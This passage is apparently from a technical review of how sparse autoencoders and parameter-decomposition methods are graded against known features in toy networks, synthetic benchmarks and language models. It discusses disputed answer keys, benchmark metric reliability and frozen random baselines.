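Each component $P_c$ has the same shape as the whole set of weights. Like an SAE, the method uses no labels. Infinitely many sets of components would add up to the weights, so the method needs further conditions to choose among them.

Dan Braun, a co-author of the 2022 report on synthetic activations, and his colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in 2025. APD asks for components that add up to the original weights, that are individually simple, and of which only a few are needed on any one input. To decide which ones an input needs, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output $f(x)$:

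$$A_c(x) \approx \big|\nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot P_c\big|$$

It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to keep the output close to the original. Simplicity here means that each component's matrices have low rank, so they read from and write to few directions.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from later in 2025, avoids the gradient estimate, which can be wrong when removing a component changes the network a lot. SPD splits each weight matrix into pieces of rank one, which read from one direction and write to one direction. Small auxiliary networks predict an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each piece, and SPD multiplies the piece by

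$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength, and the output has to stay the same regardless. A penalty on the importances pushes them down, so the method can call a piece unimportant only if changing it really makes no difference.

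The simplest test uses the toy network that compresses several features into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$. When only feature $i$ is active, the hidden activation is $f_i W_i$, so only column $i$ of the matrix matters. The answer key is therefore one component per column. With two dimensions and three features, for example, it would be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

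Both methods recovered components of this kind. SPD matched them more closely because APD tended to make its components too small. SPD was also less sensitive to its settings. Nobody seriously disputes this answer key, since it follows from how the network multiplies its inputs.

### Compressed computation

The disputed answer key belongs to a second toy network, which Braun and colleagues built to test APD. The network has 100 inputs, most of them zero at any time, and should apply a ReLU to each one, but it has only 50 neurons. If each neuron handled one function, the network would get only 50 right. The trained network had a lower loss than this arrangement would give, so it seemed to be computing all 100 functions by sharing its neurons, which is known as computation in superposition. The answer key was therefore one mechanism per function. APD found components that corresponded to individual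 functions, and this counted as a success.

Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to something else. The network stores its inputs as fixed random directions in a residual stream, adds the neurons' output to the stream, and reads the results along the same directions. The directions overlap slightly, so each input leaks into the other outputs. If $E$ is the matrix of directions, reading the inputs straight back gives

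$$E^\top E\, x = x + Mx$$

where $M$ contains the overlaps. The target was $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$, so the neurons had to supply $\text{ReLU}(x) - Mx$. Part of their task was to cancel the leakage, which the designers had not intended.

If two inputs have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.1, and the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the stream alone gives 1 and 0.1, while the target is 2 and 0. The neurons should therefore contribute 1 and −0.1. The −0.1 cancels the overlap between the two directions, which isn't part of computing a ReLU.

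Bhagat and colleagues separated the two parts of the task and varied the size of $M$. The network's advantage grew with $M$ and disappeared when they removed $M$. The neurons' directions lay mostly in the subspace belonging to the 50 largest eigenvalues of the mixing matrix. This makes sense if the neurons mainly handle the leakage, because a neuron aligned with one of these directions can correct many outputs at once.

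This undermines the answer key more than it undermines APD. The components may still accurately describe how the weights process each input. But they can't show that APD separates 100 functions sharing 50 neurons, because the network probably contains no such arrangement. In OthelloGPT, the wrong labels would have given a good dictionary a low score, whereas here the wrong account of the network led to APD being credited with a separation it may never have had to perform.

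SPD's result on the same network has a similar problem. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons by input, but critics pointed out that it left the matrix leading out of them whole. They also noted that the inputs are not really compressed when they reach the first matrix, because the residual stream has more dimensions than there are inputs. Since the directions are fixed, training cannot reduce the leakage as it could in an ordinary network.

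Another group has since trained a version of the network with a different loss function and argues that this one does compute in superposition. If the group is right, this version would provide the test of parameter decomposition that the original was meant to provide.

### Checks that separate the two explanations

A linear probe is the easiest check. If it can recover a property that no latent detects, as with most of the 180 board features, the information is available but the SAE has not isolated it. If the linear probe also fails, the answer key may be wrong. A nonlinear probe is then worth trying, because if it does much better than the linear one, the property may be a combination of simpler ones.

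Fitting the probe to part of the data can reveal what the labels leave out. If Li and colleagues had fitted a linear colour probe only to positions where Black was about to move, it should have worked almost perfectly on those positions, since "black" and "mine" refer to the same discs there. On White's turns, the same probe should have got nearly every disc's colour backwards. That pattern would have pointed directly to the relative labels.

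Unlike probes, interventions show whether the model uses a property. But they can only decide between two labellings in cases where the labellings predict different results. For example, adding a "black" direction on both players' turns would test the relative labels, under which it should help Black on one turn and White on the next. A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before OthelloGPT changed its predictions, possibly because the unedited information was still available to later layers.

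Researchers can also grade the same dictionary against different labels without retraining it. If it scores poorly against labels for black and white discs but very well against labels for "mine" and "yours", the first key was wrong. However, testing against more properties produces more accidental matches. In the 2024 study, several latents appeared to detect legal moves but actually detected empty squares. The two are easy to confuse because a move can be legal only on an empty square, and many empty squares are legal moves. Grading these latents only on positions where the square is empty would distinguish the two.

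Experimenters can retrain a toy network without whatever they suspect is producing the result, as Bhagat and colleagues did with the mixing matrix. This check does not involve a decomposition, so they can run it before anyone uses the network to grade one.

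## Whether the grades predict anything about ordinary language models

Most people who train SAEs want to use them on language models whose features nobody has listed, so they need a reason to think that grades against known ground truth also apply to those models. People make three claims about this, listed here from the strongest evidence to the weakest. The first is that a design will fail on a language model if it fails on artificial data made to suit it. The second is that artificial data reproduce the failures researchers see in language models. The third and boldest is that the design with the best grades is the best one to use on a language model.

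### When failure on easy data carries over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's lower-bound argument for SynthSAEBench works when the failure comes from something that language models share with the artificial data. Absorption is a good example, because language has many features that occur only alongside a more general one. The incentive to absorb one feature into another remains even though a language model is far more complicated than a toy model with one parent and one child. Hedging should carry over for the same reason, provided that the language model has more features than the SAE has latents.

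The argument is weaker when the artificial data exaggerate the cause of the failure. On SynthSAEBench, the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that ten trillion random features would average below 0.1 in a model with 6,000 or more dimensions. A design whose errors come mainly from overlapping directions could therefore do better on a large language model than on the benchmark. The overlap is even greater in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, where the average is roughly 0.4.

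How badly a design fails also matters. No SAE was perfect on SynthSAEBench, but the best had a mean F1 of about 0.88, and a language-model SAE with detectors that good would be very useful. So even if SAEs make errors on language models, as the lower-bound argument gives reason to expect, they could still be useful.

SynthSAEBench shows that SAEs can fail even when all the features are linear. Their failures on language models are often attributed to nonlinear features, but these aren't needed to explain them. A language model could still have nonlinear features as well, in which case a better SAE would fix only part of the problem.

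Success on artificial data is much weaker evidence about language models than failure is. TopK recovered the features almost perfectly in Korznikov and colleagues' simpler setting, but those features were equally common and independent of one another, and a language model's features are probably neither.

### Two studies of SAEs on language models

To check whether artificial data reproduce what happens in language models, one needs measurements from language models. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents, and the L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. Karvonen and colleagues compared the SAEs on eight scores:

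- Loss recovered is the same measure as in the board-game study.
- Automated interpretability has a language model describe a latent from examples and then use the description to predict which new passages will activate it.
- Sparse probing trains a classifier for a concept such as sentiment on only the few latents that respond to it most.
- Absorption is a more flexible version of the first-letter test, which also counts partial absorption.
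- RAVEL swaps some latents between two inputs to change one fact and leave others alone. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.
- Unlearning suppresses latents that respond to biology texts and checks whether the model gets worse at biology questions without getting worse at others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession. It sets a few gender latents to zero and measures how much the classifier improves at identifying professions.
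- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) sets to zero the latents that matter most to one class, and checks whether the classifier for that class suffers more than the classifiers for other classes.

Matryoshka SAEs were best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They were slightly worse than other designs at reconstruction. Their advantage on the metrics for separating concepts grew with dictionary size.

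Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs help with the practical task of training classifiers on a model's activations. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had made the front page, and ran them through Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods trained directly on the activations.

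A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will sometimes beat the baselines by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who picks the method with the best validation score for each dataset, and compared the test scores with and without SAE classifiers among the options. When SAE classifiers were available, the simulated researcher chose one on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

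The researchers expected SAEs to be more useful in difficult conditions, because a basis of separate concepts should make a classifier easier to learn. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these settings. SAE classifiers also often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to recognise mentions of a living room after a change of language. The eight selected latents included one for living rooms and another for equipment in scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant latent improved the result slightly.

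### Five matches between SynthSAEBench and language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five findings about language-model SAEs that also appear on SynthSAEBench, and conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models. Some of these matches support that conclusion better than others.

| Finding on SynthSAEBench | Evidence from language models | Main weakness of the match |
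|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka has the best latents but reconstructs poorly | Best on five of eight SAEBench scores | Another team's Matryoshka SAEs came last on the same artificial data |
| Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but has poor latents | An earlier test by Chanin | SAEBench's seven designs do not include it |
| Latents detect features less well than supervised probes | No overall gain from SAEs on 113 datasets | Almost any imperfect dictionary would show it |
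| A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision | First-letter latents in Gemma Scope | Nearly automatic |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU are almost equally good | Similar results on Gemma-2-2B at low L0 | They differ at high L0 |

A match is informative only if unrealistic data would probably not have produced it. A latent that fires more often will usually catch more occurrences of its feature but also raise more false alarms, so almost any data should show the trade-off between precision and recall. A match in the best L0 would be more informative, but the values differ. Most designs did well at an L0 of about 25 on SynthSAEBench, while classifiers on Gemma-2-2B worked best near 200.

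The gap between latents and probes has a similar problem. A classifier trained with labels on the full activations will nearly always beat a dictionary that has lost some of the information. The accuracies also differ considerably. In a later test on SynthSAEBench, Chanin found that classifiers using 16 latents detected single planted features with an accuracy above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE. With five latents of a Gemma Scope SAE, the average accuracy on the 113 datasets was about 0.80. The comparison isn't fair, since some of those datasets are hard for any method, but the two results have little in common except that probes do better.

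The near-tie between BatchTopK and JumpReLU may not hold in general. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted JumpReLU's training settings to perform well on the artificial data. When Korznikov and colleagues ran both designs on the same data at an L0 of 20, JumpReLU had a clearly higher recovery score. On Gemma-2-2B, in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *Sparse but Wrong*, the two designs behaved alike at low L0, but JumpReLU was much better for sparse probing at high L0.

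Two thirds of SynthSAEBench's features belong to trees that run from general to specific, which suits Matryoshka's nested groups and makes its good result there less surprising. The result is still the most interesting of the five, because there is no other obvious reason for badly chosen data to favour a design that reconstructs poorly. Its match with the results on language models supports the idea that they also contain many nested features, which the first-letter study had already made plausible.

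### Which results were predictions

The language-model evidence for all five findings came before SynthSAEBench. The matches are still some evidence, but weaker than a successful prediction that could have turned out wrong, because benchmark builders who already know the results can easily include the ingredients that produce them, even without meaning to.

*Sparse but Wrong* comes closest to making one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso already knew that SAEs with a low L0 did worse on practical tasks. With toy models, they worked out why this might happen and how to recognise it from the decoder. Besides the average cosine between latents, they proposed a measure based on how strongly inputs point along the latents' directions. For a batch of $B$ inputs and a dictionary of $L$ latents, it is

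$$s_n = \text{the } (nB)\text{th largest of the values } (x - b_{\text{dec}}) \cdot w_j$$

where $x$ runs over the batch and $w_j$ over the dictionary. Most latents should be irrelevant to any given input. If the latents are clean, the irrelevant ones will have dot products near zero, so $s_n$ will be small once $n$ is well above the L0. If every latent contains pieces of many features, more of the dot products will be large.

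Like the average cosine, $s_n$ was lowest at the true L0 in the toy model with 50 features. On the language models, it rose steeply below an L0 of about 200, close to where sparse probing worked best. The calculation of $s_n$ doesn't use the labels from the probing tasks, so the two could have disagreed. However, the prediction isn't fully independent, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an $n$ of about half the dictionary size worked best on language models. With smaller values of $n$, $s_n$ had no clear minimum for JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

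Hedging is a second case in which toy models led to a measurement on a language model. The measured effect was larger in narrow dictionaries, as the toy models implied. But in early work from 2022, Sharkey and colleagues found several signs that identified good settings on artificial data, and almost none of these signs appeared in their small language model.

To test whether SynthSAEBench's results carry over to language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could train Matryoshka SAEs on one with and without the separate auxiliary losses that helped on their artificial data, and see whether the scores improve there too.

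### Rankings across settings

Choosing a design by its grade requires that designs fail in the same ways on ordinary language models as on the ground-truth tests, and that they rank in roughly the same order. The table includes comparisons with published results. The figures from Korznikov and colleagues' run are average maximum cosines at an L0 of 20.

| Design | SynthSAEBench, original run | SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues | Board games | SAEBench |
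|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | First, F1 up to 0.88 | Last of four, 0.309 | Level with others on chess | First on five of eight scores |
| TopK | Not tested | First of four, 0.644 | Level with others on chess | Behind Matryoshka on those five |
| BatchTopK | Behind Matryoshka | Third, 0.322 | – | Behind Matryoshka on those five |
| JumpReLU | Behind Matryoshka | Second, 0.441 | – | Behind Matryoshka on those five |
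| L1 | Behind Matryoshka | Not tested | Below p-annealing in 2024, level in 2025 | Behind Matryoshka on those five |
| P-annealing | Not tested | Not tested | Above L1 and level with Gated in 2024 | Behind Matryoshka on those five |
| Gated | Not tested | Not tested | Level with p-annealing in 2024 | Behind Matryoshka on those five |

The table has no column for indirect object identification. Makelov and colleagues, and later Venhoff and colleagues, built their tests on this task to compare SAEs with a supervised dictionary, so the tests are less suited to ranking designs against one another.

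Only Matryoshka can be compared across every column, and its rank varies. It leads on SAEBench and in the original SynthSAEBench run, ties on chess, and comes last when another team trains it. Someone choosing a design for language models by its chess scores would have had no reason to prefer Matryoshka. The chess results may reflect the metrics more than the design, since coverage and board reconstruction measure individual pieces and involve no hierarchy of general and specific properties.

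P-annealing is a useful case because Karvonen and colleagues introduced it in their board-game study and showed its benefits there. The study could not compare it with Matryoshka, which did not yet exist. By the time of SAEBench, that was the more important comparison, and Matryoshka did better on five scores.

Even a perfect match between two of these columns would be weak evidence, because they share so few designs. Two unrelated rankings of four designs match exactly by chance one time in 24. Testing whether rankings carry over would require training the same designs with the same recipes in every setting, and no study has done this for more than two settings.

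### Checking language-model scores against planted features

A ranking's agreement with SAEBench's scores doesn't matter much if those scores are poor measures of an SAE. Chanin used planted features to test the scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven values of L0, and computed their MCC and F1 against the planted features. He then built artificial versions of three SAEBench scores and checked whether they ranked the SAEs in the same order as MCC and F1.

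For sparse probing, he tested for the presence of a single feature or a combination of two or three. He included combinations because a human concept such as "the letter L" might correspond to separate features for the capital and the lowercase letter. For TPP, he replaced four professions with four sibling features. For SCR, he chose pairs of features from different trees and trained each classifier on data in which the two always appeared together or not at all, so nothing in the data indicated which one the classifier was meant to detect.

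The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if a score orders the SAEs exactly as the answer key does, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are reversed. All the tasks here use the 4,096 most common features, which Chanin assumed the SAEs had room to learn.

| Score | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
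| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 1 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing scores track MCC fairly well, but they saturate. Accuracy on single features with 16 latents was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its usual setting of ten latents had no relation to MCC. It was more closely related to MCC when the task concerned rare features that the SAEs had not been expected to learn, which is hard to reconcile with TPP's purpose.

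SCR looks acceptable at ten latents, but Chanin also included an ideal SAE, with the planted directions and perfect firing, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to score worse. The correlation at ten latents also changed when he altered the generator, falling as low as −0.10 when features fired more often. But each altered version had only five trained SAEs, and with so few, rank correlations of 0.5 in either direction are common by chance.

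Chanin also tracked four SAEs through training on Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown but a sensible score should generally improve as training proceeds. TPP got worse during training in all four whenever it removed 50 or more latents, and SCR got worse in two of the four even at its usual setting. Both scores had already failed against planted features, so this is some of the better evidence that the results of a synthetic test can carry over to language models, although it concerns scoring methods, not SAE designs.

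Chanin advises researchers to stop using TPP and SCR. Of the scores he tested, he found sparse probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets the most reliable, partly because the original SAEBench version uses only five datasets. He also warns against reading much into small differences in scores. When he trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three random seeds each, the best variant on several scores changed with each seed. If a researcher had trained each variant only once, the choice between them would have depended mostly on the seed.

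The audit slightly weakens the case for Matryoshka on SAEBench, since two of its five wins were on TPP and SCR. The other three wins are unaffected. The TPP result is more doubtful than the SCR one, because Karvonen and colleagues based their SCR results on removing 20 latents, where SCR still correlated positively with MCC on synthetic data.

Even the recommended score, sparse probing, can't detect a ruined decoder. On a Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but contributed some other latent's direction. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores changed no more than their normal noise, because they depend only on when latents fire. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and TPP and SCR fell to about zero. So TPP and SCR can detect this damage, even though they rank ordinary SAEs poorly.

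### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE on a language model can score if training never changes an essential part of it. They trained three kinds of SAE restricted in this way.

- With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction, and the SAE learns only when to use it.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random direction in the activations, and the SAE learns the latent's threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction.
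- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They included the soft-frozen version because they had noticed that the loss of ordinary SAEs levels off early, while the directions are still near where they started. They trained SAEs on layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens and 32 latents per dimension (73,728 latents for Gemma). The restricted SAEs had the same starting weights and training data as the fully trained ones.

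| Score | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The gaps are small in practice, but not all of them are noise. Using another Gemma SAE, Chanin estimated that a reliable difference is at least about 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent. By that rough standard, training the whole SAE improved interpretability, but the improvement in probing is uncertain.

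The partly random autoencoders still learn a good deal. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can learn when each latent should fire, and sparse probing and interpretability measure only that. A soft-frozen direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature that was at right angles to its starting point. If the starting directions are spread evenly, the closest of 73,728 will start with a cosine of about 0.1 with a given feature and can reach about 0.68 by turning. That is far from random, though it would fail the recovery threshold of 0.8 used on synthetic data.

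Chanin cites the frozen SAEs as complementary to his own audit, and one of his controls helps to interpret them. He replaced a trained SAE's weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep the same L0. Interpretability fell from 0.79 to 0.69, accuracy on the 113-dataset version of sparse probing from 0.88 to 0.75, and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29. The scores can therefore identify a completely random SAE, but they don't reliably identify one that has learned about half of what it should. Shi and colleagues also cite the frozen SAEs, as a warning that a high score can arise with directions that "barely move" from their random start. That phrase understates how large a 37-degree move is in this setting.

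Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. This seems right, since an interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence of recovery if an SAE with mostly random directions gets 0.87. The conclusion also applies to the scores that Chanin recommends keeping. The scores may still help to choose between designs, since that requires only that better SAEs tend to score higher.

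The result doesn't show that fully trained SAEs failed to find the language models' features. They may have found many of them with almost no effect on their scores. Synthetic data would distinguish these cases because it comes with an answer key. On SynthSAEBench, a frozen random decoder with 4,096 latents would have an average maximum cosine of only about 0.15 with the planted features, however well its encoder had learned when to activate each latent. Running the restricted SAEs on such data and computing both the key-based and key-free scores would show how much real recovery the key-free scores can fail to reflect.

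### Features that are not single directions

All the keys for synthetic data described so far contain one direction per feature, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work that found some concepts in language models arranged in circles.

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. An SAE could learn one latent per day and reconstruct every day perfectly with a single active latent. An experimenter who planted the circle might list its horizontal and vertical axes as the two true features. Seven evenly spaced directions always include one close to each axis, so the MCC would be about 0.99. But each latent fires on one day, while each axis has a nonzero value on six or seven, so the F1 would be below 0.3. The experimenter could equally well list the seven days as the features, and the same SAE would then score perfectly on both. None of these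 grades measures whether the SAE has revealed that the days form a circle, which is the more interesting question.

Researchers could plant curved features and design a score for them, such as whether a group of latents covers the right plane. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to extend SynthSAEBench in this way but expect the evaluation to be difficult. Cosine and F1 would not be enough, because both compare one latent with one feature.

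Labels from real text are limited in a different way, because they cover only the concepts somebody thought to label. With one latent per dataset, a test on 113 datasets examines at most 113 latents, which is under 0.2% of a dictionary with 65,536. The quality of the remaining latents doesn't affect the score. Automated interpretability doesn't need a list of concepts, because it samples latents at random and has a language model propose what each one detects. However, it gives a high score to any pattern that is easy to describe, whether or not the model being studied uses it, and a low score to a real feature that has no simple description in words.

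According to SynthSAEBench, the most important limitation of artificial data is that it leaves out phenomena in real networks that nobody has thought to model. Researchers can plant a circle because somebody has already found circles in a language model, but they can't plant a kind of structure that nobody has discovered, or know how an SAE would handle it.
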